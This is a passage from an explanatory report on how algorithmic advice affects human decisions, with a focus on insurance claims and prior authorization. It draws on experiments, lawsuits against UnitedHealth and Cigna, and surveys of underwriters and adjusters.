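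Arni and Körtner think that the caseworkers were avoiding blame. Without a prediction, a supervisor cannot easily tell whether a long spell of unemployment reflects a hard case or a lazy caseworker. With a prediction of 60 days on record, a spell of 200 days looks like the caseworker's fault. In the researchers' model, the supervisor expects the case to end within *κ* × *p* days, where *p* is the prediction and *κ* is how much slack the supervisor allows. If the caseworker expects *b* days without extra help, and effort *e* shortens this to *b* × (1 − *e*), she can avoid blame by choosing

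*e* = 1 − *κp* / *b*

With *κ* = 1 and an expected duration of 100 days, she needs an effort of 0.2 to meet a prediction of 80 days and no effort to meet one of 120 days. A prediction of 20 days would require an effort of 0.8, and she may decide that she will miss the target whatever she does. The pressure is therefore greatest when the target is demanding but within reach, which fits the large increase in meetings when both she and the algorithm expected a short spell.

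When caseworkers saw no prediction, they did not hold more early meetings with the people they expected to find work quickly. This counts against the alternative explanation that caseworkers prefer easy cases, which economists call cream-skimming, but it does not establish the blame explanation. The researchers built their model to explain results they already had, and they assumed that supervisors compared outcomes with the predictions.

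A predicted return-to-work date could have the same effect in workers' compensation. An examiner might keep phoning a man with a sprained wrist, whom the software expects back in three weeks, and neglect a man with a back injury because nobody will be surprised if he stays off work. A recommended decision creates a different pressure, which is to follow it to avoid blame. Arni and Körtner cite research by Albright on bail decisions, in which judges faced less blame for a bad outcome if they had followed the algorithm's recommendation. A nurse who follows a recommendation to refuse an operation may feel similarly safe, even if she thinks the refusal is wrong. Pay can also change where people put their effort, as it seems to have done for the Chinese insurance agents who neglected health questions to make more sales.

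Blame can be the cause in a claims office only if managers can see the advice or handlers think they can. An insurer can therefore test this by showing the advice to all handlers and randomly varying whether their managers see it too. It can also ask handlers, in confidence, what they would have decided if nobody were going to review the claim. If the confidential answers match the expert panel's more often than the filed decisions do, handlers are able to make better decisions than the ones they file. If blame is the cause, ordinary records should show overrides dropping soon after managers begin to count them, with no gain in accuracy, and work shifting towards claims with a target that somebody checks.

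### Skill: what remains when the advice is gone

Advice may change a handler's decisions only while it is on the screen, or it may change what she can do without it. The Chilean accident insurer could have tested which of these its alert did by switching it off, but it extended the alert to all its clinics instead. If the doctors had learned from the alert that certain injuries are rarely work-related, they would have kept refusing more of those claims without it, whereas approvals would have returned to their old level if they were only complying.

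In *Precise or Broad?*, Blaettchen and Sinchaisri ran online experiments that gave people advice and then removed it. Participants drove a virtual electric car along a motorway and decided when and how much to charge it, first on their own, then with advice, then on their own again. Some got precise advice, such as an exact amount to charge, and others got a broad strategy that they had to turn into a number themselves.

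The researchers' model explains why the two might leave different traces. What a person carries over to a later task is

(1 − *δ*)² × *α* + (1 − *δ*) × *β* × *e*

Here *δ* is how much the new task differs from the old one, from 0 for the same task to 1 for an unrelated one. The ease of following the advice without thinking is *α*, the effort she put in while she had it is *e*, and *β* is how well the advice turned that effort into understanding. Precise advice has a high *α* and broad advice a high *β*. The first term shrinks faster as the tasks diverge, so copied answers lose their usefulness sooner than understanding does. With the model's illustrative values, precise advice leaves her with slightly more than broad advice if the task stays the same (0.51 against 0.48) and less if the new task is halfway different (0.13 against 0.17). Neither leaves her with anything for an unrelated task.

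The experiments broadly supported this. Precise advice helped most while people had it, but broad advice could help more afterwards if the new task was substantially but not completely different. A nurse who has always been given advice like "refuse, no physiotherapy on file" may therefore cope well when the software is down for a day, but badly when the policy begins to accept injections in place of physiotherapy.

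These participants were learning something new. There is less evidence that experienced people lose a skill they already have, and Sánchez's search of the medical literature found only one study that measured this directly. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help them spot adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time (226 of 795) in the three months before it was introduced, and 22.4% of the time (145 of 648) in the three months after.

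A six-point fall is large for such a short time, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. But they had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so changes in the patients or the season may explain some of the fall. They also could not tell whether the doctors had become worse at recognizing adenomas or had just got used to searching less hard.

None of the studies of Chilean doctors, VA raters, Dutch assessors, medical coders and mental health auditors tested for lost skill, so they don't show whether claims handlers lose any. The colonoscopy result is a poor guide to how much they might lose, because an endoscopist has to notice a small growth as it passes on a screen, while a claims handler can stop, reread a page and look up the rule. Handlers may therefore keep more of their skill, provided they still know what to look for.

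An insurer can learn more by withdrawing the tool from a few randomly chosen handlers for longer than a week. In the earlier example, nurses who had just lost the summary tool got 78 of 100 requests right, six fewer than if they had never used it. If they get 83 right after six weeks, they had mostly lost the habit of searching. If they still get 78 right, they have probably forgotten how to judge some kinds of request and need training. The sample should include requests that depend on a recently changed rule, because the electric-car experiments suggest that copied answers fail first on those.

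An insurer can get an early warning from software outages, without running an experiment. If handlers refer many more claims to a supervisor during an outage than they did before the tool existed, they may no longer trust their own judgement. The insurer should look at newer staff separately, because those who joined after the tool arrived may never have learned to decide without it. If so, they have no lost skill for practice to restore.

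### When one cause leads to another

These causes can also reinforce each other. A handler who has lost practice needs longer to check a claim, which raises the cost *C* in Dell'Acqua's model. If *C* doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 while the advice stays 85% accurate, the share of claims she decides without checking rises from 51% to 68%, and her errors rise from 16 to 41 per 1,000. A manager who sees from her records that she opens few documents might conclude that she is lazy. Blame can also discourage checking, because a handler has little reason to look for grounds to disagree with the software if disagreeing always means a difficult conversation.

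It therefore makes sense to test unaided judgement first. If handlers without the software still decide as well as they used to, the insurer can then vary the accuracy of the advice, ask for probabilities and hide the advice from managers. If they decide worse, the other tests are harder to interpret, because a handler who cannot judge the claim will do badly even if she reads carefully and feels safe disagreeing with the advice.

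## Choosing what to show, when, and for which cases

An insurer can choose when claims handlers see advice, which claims come with it, and which claims go to a person at all. The main experiments on these choices were done outside insurance. Participants judged mock criminal cases, predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their release, chose which fictional job applicants to hire, checked facts, approved car loans, and decided which families to investigate.

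### Judging before seeing the advice

A simple remedy for over-reliance is to make handlers record their own decision before they see the software's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this with mock criminal cases in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024).

In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. The statements in each case all pointed the same way. A supposed AI system, which the researchers had scripted, gave the right answer in two cases and the wrong one in the third. One group of 76 saw the AI's answer, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement with the AI's answer off the screen. The other 74 gave their own judgement first, and then confirmed or changed the AI's answer. In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers from several countries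 each judged nine cases. The AI was wrong in three of them, and the evidence was even clearer than in the first experiment.

| Correct when the AI was wrong | AI first | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, own judgement, AI off the screen | 37% | 66% |
| Experiment 1, confirming or changing the AI's answer | 34% | 43% |
| Experiment 2, confirming or changing the AI's answer, all three cases | 30% | 31% |

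The first row measures the harm that wrong advice does by comparing people who had seen the wrong answer with people who had not. The other two rows measure whether judging first protects people from that harm, and neither difference is statistically significant. In the first experiment, 49 of the 74 people who judged first were right before they saw the AI's mistake, but only 32 were right afterward.

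In the first experiment, only 25 of the 150 people accepted the AI's mistake outright, while 67 chose "medium", a compromise between the AI and the evidence. Counting how often claims handlers accept wrong advice would miss this kind of error. For example, a nurse reviewing a claim might reject a wrong recommendation to refuse 20 days of rehabilitation, but approve only ten.

Agudo and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which judging first had better results. In one, people looking for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal were less misled by wrong advice if they answered before seeing it. In the other, people predicted defendants' behaviour most accurately when they made a prediction and then had a chance to revise it. The participants in the mock cases were also members of the public with no experience of such decisions. The mock cases are therefore a reason to test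 the procedure before relying on it, but they don't prove that it never works.

Deciding before seeing the tool's output takes longer, because the handler has to read the whole file without its help. Suppose a nurse needs 12 minutes for a request on her own and nine with a summary tool. If she decides first and then spends a minute comparing her answer with the tool's, she needs 13, so 30 requests take 6.5 hours instead of 4.5. If the insurer wants first decisions only to measure the tool's influence, it can require them on a random tenth of the requests, which would add about 12 minutes to the 4.5 hours.

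Agudo and colleagues suggest another use for the first judgement. A person decides, the AI gives a second opinion, and someone else settles any disagreement. They did not test this, but it would at least stop the first person from changing a correct decision after seeing wrong advice.

### Advice only when it is likely to help

Software can also use a person's first judgement to determine whether they need advice. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, built a system that does this for predictions of whether a defendant released before trial would commit another crime or miss a court date. They drew on an earlier experiment in which people made a prediction, saw an algorithm's estimate and could then revise their own. The first prediction was at least as accurate as the algorithm's in 66% of cases, and more accurate in 36%. In about a third of that 36%,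 seeing the algorithm's estimate made people's predictions worse.

Their system combines a risk model with an advising policy. The risk model, trained on about 47,000 past defendants, estimates the probability that the defendant will break the terms, and the policy determines whether to show this estimate. Noti and Chen trained the policy on 6,250 predictions that people had made on their own, each labelled by whether the model's estimate was closer to what the defendant actually did. A person first enters a prediction. The policy then uses that prediction, the defendant's details and the model's estimate to predict whether the model will be more accurate. If so, the person sees the estimate and can revise their prediction. Otherwise the first prediction stands.

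In the test, 1,096 online workers each made predictions for 50 defendants. The score in the table is 1 minus the squared gap between the prediction and the outcome. For example, if a worker predicts a 30% risk and the defendant keeps to the terms, the worker scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

| When people saw the model's estimate | Right choice to show or withhold it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 52.5% | 0.719 |
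| On random cases | 58.4% | 0.755 |
| Always, after a first prediction | 42.0% | 0.770 |
| When the policy expected it to help | 74.1% | 0.781 |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 100% | 0.825 |

Selective advice beat constant advice, but only by 0.011. People with selective advice still did slightly worse than the model alone, which scored about 0.80. On a simpler score that does not square the gap, they did slightly better than the model. The policy in the last row can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the outcome in advance, but its result suggests that a more accurate policy could help much more.

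People also followed selective advice more closely, adopting the estimate exactly 74% of the time, compared with 31% when they always saw it. Rarity may be part of the reason, because among people who saw advice on random cases, those who happened to see less of it followed it more often. People who always saw advice also almost stopped predicting a risk of zero, which the model never predicted. People without advice predicted zero in about a tenth of cases and were more accurate than usual when they did, and people with selective advice still made these predictions.

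Selective advice also changed the kinds of mistake people made. If predictions above 30% count as high risk, people with selective advice rated 23% of the defendants who kept to the terms as high risk, compared with 38% under constant advice. But they missed 51% of those who broke the terms, compared with 42%. About a third of the defendants broke them, so for every 1,000 defendants, selective advice prevented about 102 false alarms and added about 31 misses. It was worse than constant advice if a miss does more than 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. An insurer might welcome the same shift in a tool that flags requests to refuse, because a false alarm there is a wrongful refusal, but the shift would be harmful in a tool that flags requests to approve, where a miss is a wrongful refusal.

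Handlers still have to decide every claim themselves before this kind of selective advice can work. The insurer also needs several thousand unaided decisions, each with a reference decision, and should collect them before it gives everyone the tool.

### Recommendations that allow for how people respond

Software can take people's responses into account without asking for a first judgement. McLaughlin and Spiess treat a recommendation a little like a prescription, which has no effect on a patient who doesn't take it. In their framework, the outcome of each case depends on what the person would decide alone and whether she would follow the recommendation:

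final decision = the recommendation, if there is one and she follows it; otherwise, her own decision

A recommendation therefore matters only in cases where she follows it and would have decided differently without it. The best recommendation does the most good in those cases, even if it is often wrong in the others. The framework assumes that advice never pushes anyone toward the opposite of what it recommends.

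McLaughlin and Spiess tested the idea on 1,083 online participants, who each made 25 decisions about whether to hire an invented applicant. Whether an applicant was good depended on the job and the applicant's personality type. Participants were told the job and the software had the type, and either fact alone was enough to get 76% of the decisions right. All the engineers were good, so participants could hire them without help, but applicants for sales and communications jobs were harder to judge.

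"Predictive" software recommended whatever was right for most applicants of a given type. "Complementary" software excluded engineers and recommended whatever was right for most of the other applicants of that type. Their recommendations differed for only one of the five types. Each also had a version that gave no recommendation for two of the types.

| Recommendations | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
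| None | 69.5% |
| Predictive | 76.2% |
| Predictive, silent on two types | 78.8% |
| Complementary | 81.6% |
| Complementary, silent on two types | 80.1% |

The predictive software gave the best answers on its own, but participants decided better with the complementary software, and better than the software could have done alone. Staying silent on some types improved the predictive advice but not the complementary advice. A perfectly rational participant would have done best with the complementary version that was silent on two types, making only one mistake. Real participants got about a fifth of the decisions wrong, and McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that the more complicated advice was harder to use.

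Claims handlers would find such advice harder to use than the participants did. The participants could see exactly how the software chose its recommendations, and about 35% of those who started had dropped out after failing questions about the task. The software and the participants also had no information in common, whereas a nurse and a claims tool often read the same submission.

Advice that relies on people to overrule it can also be dangerous. Suppose software finds no physiotherapy record in 100 requests, of which 60 should be approved. In 40 of those 60, the notes are on a scanned page that the software cannot read but a nurse can. Without such a page, she has nothing else to go on and follows the recommendation. If the software always recommends approval, 60 of the final decisions are right. If it always recommends refusal and the nurse overrules it whenever she finds the notes, 80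 are right.

But recommending refusal gives worse results than recommending approval if nurses overrule the refusal in fewer than half of the requests with notes. Even if they overrule it whenever they should, recommending refusal replaces 40 wrongful approvals with 20 wrongful refusals, which does more harm overall if a wrongful refusal is more than twice as harmful as a wrongful approval. It may be safer to tell the nurse only that the software found no record and could not read the scanned pages. She then has no recommendation to copy, although a similar note on VA's blood pressure sheets did not prevent every such error.

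### Dividing claims between people and software

Some claims may need no handler. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a study of fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) worked out how to identify which cases can be decided without a person.

Their method uses one measure, *V*(*x*), which is the share of cases people get right when they see the AI's estimate *x* of the probability that a statement is true. The AI has to be calibrated, so that statements it rates at 80% are true 80% of the time. If it decided alone, it would be right on 80% of those statements by calling them all true, and on 80% of the statements it rates at 20% by calling them all false. Its accuracy alone is therefore the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*. The AI should decide the cases where this accuracy is higher than *V*(*x*), and people should decide the rest.

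To estimate *V*, the researchers had 1,501 Americans each judge 30 statements based on Wikipedia. Participants could search the web and saw a probability from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that had no web access in the test. The estimates at three of the probabilities show the pattern.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | People who see it | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% right | 76% right |
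| 57% | 64% right | 57% right |
| 81% | 79% right | 81% right |

Participants were more accurate than the AI when it gave a probability between 33% and 69%. Outside that range, they would have done better by copying the AI, but they trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true.

The shape of *V* also shows how much to tell people. Suppose half the claims in a batch score 40% and half score 60%. If nurses get 80% of the claims right when they see the exact scores and 77% right when they see "50%" on every claim, the exact scores help. If they instead get 83% right with the vaguer number because it makes them read more carefully, the insurer should hide the exact scores. That could happen where good advice greatly reduces effort, as in Dell'Acqua's model. The fact-checkers spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain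 it was true than when it gave 50%, but this was not enough to make hiding the exact probabilities worthwhile.

The researchers then tested five designs on new participants, who judged 40 statements each. The times in the table are averages over all statements, counting those the AI decided as zero.

| Design | Correct | Seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI predictions | 68.9% | 48 |
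| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 72.3% | 45 |
| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 72.5% | 45 |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its predictions | 74.7% | 16 |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest and see its predictions | 74.9% | 20 |

The AI alone would have been right on about 73.3% of the statements. Dividing them between the AI and people improved on that and saved more than half of the participants' time. But showing people the AI's prediction on the uncertain statements added only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. An insurer that lets software settle the clear claims might therefore lose little accuracy by hiding the software's prediction on the others, and its handlers would keep practising their own judgement.

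In a hypothetical example of the method, the software estimates the probability that each of 1,000 authorization requests should be approved, and an expert panel rules on all of them.

| Requests | Software's probability of approval | Software alone | Nurses who see the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 97% | 582 right | 570 right |
| 250 | 60% | 150 right | 200 right |
| 150 | 10% | 135 right | 129 right |

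If every error counts the same, software should approve the first group and refuse the third, and nurses should decide the second. That gives 917 correct decisions, compared with 899 if nurses decide everything and 867 if software does. But all 15 of the software's mistakes in the third group would be wrongful refusals. If the nurses' 21 mistakes in that group were five wrongful refusals and 16 wrongful approvals, the nurses would do less harm as long as a wrongful refusal is more than 1.6 times as bad as a wrongful approval. Having nurses decide both the second and third groups would give 911 correct decisions, six fewer than the maximum. This supports the common practice of automating approvals but not denials.

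The method's main practical advantage is that an insurer can estimate *V* from ordinary work in which handlers see calibrated scores, and then predict the results of many designs without trying each one. It needs reference decisions for a random sample at every score level, and it assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. That was not quite true of the fact-checkers. Without AI predictions, they were right on 68.9% of statements, while the method had predicted 67.3%, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also easier for people. The same is probably true of claims, so an insurer should test the chosen design on a small scale before adopting it.

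### Software that approves car loans alone

The strongest case for full automation comes from an experiment at one of the ten largest US car lenders. The lender randomly sent loan applications either to software that decided alone or to human underwriters. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) found that the software's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate.

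Slides that Jansen and colleagues presented in 2021 show what these percentages mean. The lender received about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships and made some 140,000 loans. Profit was 26.4% on the human underwriters' loans and 2.7 percentage points higher on the software's. The software's loans had a probability of default 1.6 points lower and interest rates 0.44 points higher, so some of the extra profit probably came from charging customers more. The comparison covers only loans the lender made, and nobody knows how the people it turned away would have repaid.

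People and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. Their results differed most on complex loans and where underwriters had a reason to bend the rules. The lender restricted lending to high-risk borrowers when the loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. Just below that limit, underwriters accepted riskier borrowers at lower interest rates, possibly to win business from competing lenders. After three years, the default rate on loans just below the limit was eight percentage points lower for the software than for the underwriters.

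These results are relevant to claims decisions where the main loss is money the insurer can later recover or repay, such as a duplicate bill. They are a poor guide to refusing medical care. A lender does not owe anyone a loan, and someone it refuses can apply elsewhere, but an insurer has already taken the patient's premiums and promised to pay for covered treatment. She usually cannot get another insurer to pay for an operation she needs now, and going without it may leave her in pain for months or cause damage that a later payment cannot undo.

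An insurer can also save money by wrongly refusing a claim. The lender's profit, by contrast, reflects both kinds of mistake, because it loses money on bad loans and gives up profit when it refuses good customers. Suppose an insurer refuses 100 operations that cost $20,000 each, and 13 of the patients were entitled to them. Unless those patients appeal, the insurer saves $260,000 by not paying for operations it had promised to cover. If a trial measured the benefit of claims software by money saved, that $260,000 would count as a benefit.

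### Social workers who gained most on complex cases

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes an experiment in which people with advice made better decisions, although they did not simply follow it. It took place in a large county in Colorado, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. They can investigate only about 30% of the reports.

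From November 2020 to March 2022, the teams could see a risk score only for some families, chosen at random. The study followed 4,681 children. The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. It relied mostly on the family's earlier contact with child protection services and did not use the new report. Workers looked at the score only after someone had read the whole report aloud. They did not have to use the score, but they recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

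Children whose families had a score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, a drop of about 0.034 per child from an average of 0.166, although the evidence for this result alone is not strong (*p* = 0.07). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). All six components fell, but none did so by a statistically significant amount at the 5% level. The researchers had chosen the components in advance, but not how to combine them. They found no clear change in new reports to the agency or in the number of children taken into care.

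The teams seem to have chosen better which families to investigate, without investigating more families overall or more of those with high scores. Among the children they did not investigate, those whose families had a score later came to less harm, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognizing low-risk cases. Among the children they did investigate, the share with an injury rose from 6% to 11%.

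Grimon and Mills think that the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what the report added. A family with many old reports gets a high score, but another visit may do little good if investigators were there last month, while a family with a lower score may need a visit urgently because a violent partner has just moved in. Teams with the score more often mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in their notes. This evidence is fairly weak, since a model that predicted from the notes' topics whether a team had the score did only slightly better than chance.

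Almost all the benefit came from complex cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. The car loan underwriters, by contrast, did worst relative to software on complex loans. One likely reason is that the social workers had important information that the score left out. They also discussed each case as a group and weren't trying to make a sale. The county never let the algorithm decide alone, but the researchers' simulations suggest that the algorithm would have done worse by itself than the workers did with its help.

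An insurer could try a similar design for prior authorization. A nurse would read the new request first and then see a summary or score based on the patient's earlier claims, without a recommended decision. This is most likely to help if the request contains information the score doesn't use, such as a surgeon's letter about a recent fall. If the software has used the letter, the nurse may count the same evidence twice.

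## Giving the human reviewer time and authority to disagree

The Colorado social workers had time to discuss each report and were free to ignore the score. US health insurers also say that people make their decisions, at least when they refuse care on medical grounds. But a human reviewer could be a doctor who spends half an hour on a file or one who signs a list of refusals. Lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Cigna, two of the largest US health insurers, are about whether anyone really reviewed the claims.

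### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Older patients often need weeks of care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, has a tool, nH Predict, that estimates how much care they will need. *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2023) describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. In July the insurer stopped paying for his nursing facility because it considered him ready to leave. He and his family lost several appeals and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

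His estate and other plaintiffs accuse UnitedHealth of using the tool in place of doctors. The company replied that it uses the tool only to help plan care, not to make coverage decisions. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not refuse it. The company says a coordinator who cannot tell whether care is medically necessary refers the case to one of about 122 doctors, who examines the patient's clinical information and decides.

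Even if a doctor makes every decision to refuse a claim, the tool could still influence which cases doctors see. Suppose it predicts a stay of 17 days. On day 17, the coordinator starts to question whether the patient still needs the facility and refers the case to a doctor. The doctor may judge it carefully, but without the prediction the coordinator might have approved another week.

Coordinators may also have had a reason to stay close to the prediction. Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If the target applied to a coordinator's average, and she had 50 patients with 20 projected days each, she could exceed the projections by only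 ten days across all of them. One patient who needed 11 extra days would put her over the limit unless another went home early. She would have the authority to approve those days, but she could be disciplined for using it.

The main statements about the tool have very different standing:

| Statement | Standing |
|---|---|
| nH Predict refused care in place of doctors | The plaintiffs allege it, UnitedHealth denies it, and the court has not decided |
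| The tool was wrong 90% of the time | The plaintiffs allege it, based on successful appeals |
| naviHealth wanted stays within 1% of the projection | Potter reports it from internal documents, and the court has made no finding |
| UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital more than doubled | A Senate investigation found it, but that does not establish the cause |
| The plaintiffs can sue for breach of contract | The court has ruled that they can |

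The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) includes the Senate finding and places the increase after UnitedHealth began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth adopted the contractor and its tool together, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. naviHealth's staff might have been stricter than their predecessors even without the software.

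In the same order, the court dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It kept the contract claims because UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. It left the question of whether the company broke that promise for later in the case.

According to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), one measure of the damages is how much members overpaid for a claims review they did not get. On that theory, UnitedHealth could owe money even to a member whose care it was right not to cover. The plaintiffs could therefore win even if the tool had not made decisions worse.

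A trial is at least a year away. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected members, and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defence, gave the plaintiffs' experts until 14 October and told both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines.

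### Refusing claims in batches

According to Potter, the plaintiffs suing Cigna allege that a system called PxDx let the company's doctors refuse claims in batches, at a rate of about one a second. The average usually quoted is 1.2 seconds. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) estimate that a trained reviewer can need tens of minutes for the clinical review of one prior authorization request. The patient's records can run to hundreds of pages, and the insurer's guidelines to dozens. The researchers work for a company that sells software for this task, so they have an interest in describing it as slow, but even if their estimate is too high, 1.2 seconds is not enough time to read a medical record.

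If the figure is right, the doctors relied on the software's sorting and added almost nothing. The refusals may still have been correct. Suppose a plan covers a blood test only for patients with a listed diagnosis, and the bill gives a different one. Comparing the codes is enough to apply that rule. A doctor would help only if she noticed that the code was wrong or that the record contained a second diagnosis, and she would have to open the record to do that.

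Cigna is fighting the case. In 2023 it said that PxDx only matched codes and did not involve AI. Even if so, a doctor can accept a simple sorting program's output as uncritically as a more advanced program's prediction. According to Potter, the case was still open in late September 2026, as was one against Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict.

### What appeals show about the tools

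In 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers decided nearly 50 million prior authorization requests and refused 3.2 million of them, according to Potter. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals and left the other 2.8 million unchallenged. They won more than 80% of the appeals, which reversed roughly 310,000 refusals, or about one in ten.

These figures justify examining how insurers refuse care, but they combine refusals made with and without algorithmic advice. Stanford Health Policy notes that studies found high reversal rates even before AI. *'Risks of supercharged flaws' persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say*, from Becker's, quotes Mello and colleagues as saying that no study has compared denials, or reversals on appeal, in reviews with and without AI. If insurers lose 80% of appeals whether or not their reviewers had a tool, the tool is unlikely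 to be the main cause of those losses.

The 90% error rate in the UnitedHealth case has an even weaker basis. The plaintiffs allege that patients won over 90% of appeals but that only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal. If that share applied to 10,000 people whose care the insurer had refused, 20 would appeal and about 18 would win. The other 9,980 refusals could be mostly right or mostly wrong. Lokken, whose estate leads the case, lost his appeals, so the refusal of his care would count as correct by this measure.

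### Time to read the file

In the January 2026 Health Affairs article that Becker's describes, Mello and colleagues argue that reviewers who read an AI-written summary first may be anchored by it, giving it too much influence over how they interpret everything after it. Suppose a summary describes a patient as "walking independently", but the therapist wrote that she can manage only ten metres with a frame. A reviewer who reads the summary first may take the therapist's note as confirmation that she can go home, while one who starts with the note is more likely to see that she could not get from her bed to her kitchen.

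The reviewer needs time to read the original record to correct that first impression, and insurers have not published how long their staff spend on the files they refuse. Mello and colleagues consider this more relevant than how quickly an insurer responds overall. An overall average can hide how long reviewers spend on refusals. If software instantly approves 900 of 1,000 requests and reviewers spend 20 minutes on each of the other 100, the average is two minutes. The average is the same if reviewers handle all 1,000 and spend two minutes on each.

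The time a UnitedHealth doctor has to review each case depends on how many cases coordinators refer. The company has about 16 coordinators for every doctor. If each coordinator referred two cases a day, a doctor working eight hours would have about 15 minutes per case. If each referred five, she would have about six. These referral rates are invented, and some cases take much less time than others, but we could judge the quality of the review better from the real rate than from the fact that a doctor signs each refusal.

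Insurers can argue that automation gives reviewers more time. Mello and colleagues accept that software could approve clearly allowable requests, which would shorten waits and free people for complex cases. Suppose reviewers have ten minutes for each of 1,000 requests, and software takes over 800 of them. If the insurer keeps all its reviewers, they have 50 minutes for each remaining request. If it cuts four fifths of them, the remaining reviewers still have ten minutes per request, but now most of the requests are difficult. The same software could therefore make refusals better or worse, depending on how the insurer uses the time saved.

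Insurers also argue that people make many mistakes without AI. Stanford Health Policy agrees that human reviewers and older algorithms both often make mistakes. This makes it unfair to judge a tool against a perfect reviewer, but it does not show that reviewers do better with the tool than without it. Mello complains that insurers have not shared the information that would support their claims.

### Authority to disagree

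Mello and colleagues also warn that organizations may press reviewers to side with the tool's recommendations, and that reviewers may lack the expertise or incentives to question them. A target like the one Potter describes would add to this pressure, because it makes disagreement visible to a manager. An insurer could also do so by accident, for instance by requiring reviewers to explain in writing whenever they disagree with the software but not when they agree.

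Some tools never show the reviewer a recommendation to refuse. The one that Selvaraj and colleagues describe recommends only approval or referral to a person. But a nurse who receives a referred case knows that the software did not approve it, and may take that as a hint to refuse. To test this, an insurer could add to her queue some unmarked cases that the software would have approved. If she refuses more of them than colleagues who receive the same cases in an ordinary mixed queue, the referral itself is influencing her.

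A survey of underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer accepts and at what price, suggests that formal authority to override a model may not be enough. Larzelere (2021), in *The Cognitive and Emotional Reactions of Commercial Casualty Insurance Underwriters*, received usable answers from 46 underwriters, 28 of whom worked with predictive models. Although 27 of those 28 could override the model always or sometimes, 24 of them had used a result they disagreed with. Many said that company guidelines required it, that they lacked the confidence to override the model, or that they did not feel strongly enough to ask for approval. Sixteen of the 24 felt frustrated.

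Seven of the 28 underwriters said they now examined risks less because they knew they would have to follow the model whatever their own analysis showed. In Dell'Acqua's model, by contrast, people stop checking because the advice is good. Telling these underwriters to be more careful would probably not help unless the company also made it easier for them to act on what they found.

The survey is only weak evidence about claims. Larzelere, who had become frustrated with a rigid model in his own job, recruited the underwriters from his professional contacts. He asked whether they had ever given way to the model, so someone who did it once in 20 years counts the same as someone who does it every day. He also had no correct decisions to compare against, so the model may have been right in many of the cases where they gave way.

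### What claims adjusters write about AI

More recent complaints come from claims adjusters, who investigate and settle claims. Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers, found that 98% of adjusters' comments about AI between June 2025 and May 2026 were critical, compared with 53% across all jobs (Claims Journal, 2026). One reviewer described spending 15 to 20 minutes correcting AI mistakes because supervisors did not verify anything. Another complained that the company forced employees to use AI and tracked each person's use. Taylor (2026), in *You Know Who Really Hates AI*, quotes a reviewer who accused an employer of "asking humans not to use their thoughts and brains".

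TechSpot reports a fuller account from Ahmad Jackson, a former adjuster at a major insurer. His company used AI to record the first details of a claim, so that routine cases would move faster and difficult ones would go to people. He said it often put claims in the wrong category, and adjusters then had to transfer the files and deal with faulty summaries. If other companies have the same problem, AI meant to save adjusters time could be leaving them with less.

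The 98% covers only adjusters who chose to write a review and mentioned AI in it, not all adjusters. Some were probably writing more about their jobs than about the quality of the software. Carrier Management (2026) lists fear of replacement as one of the main reasons for the criticism, along with pressure to use AI and worse work. According to TechSpot, employment in the sector fell by 21% between May 2025 and May 2026.

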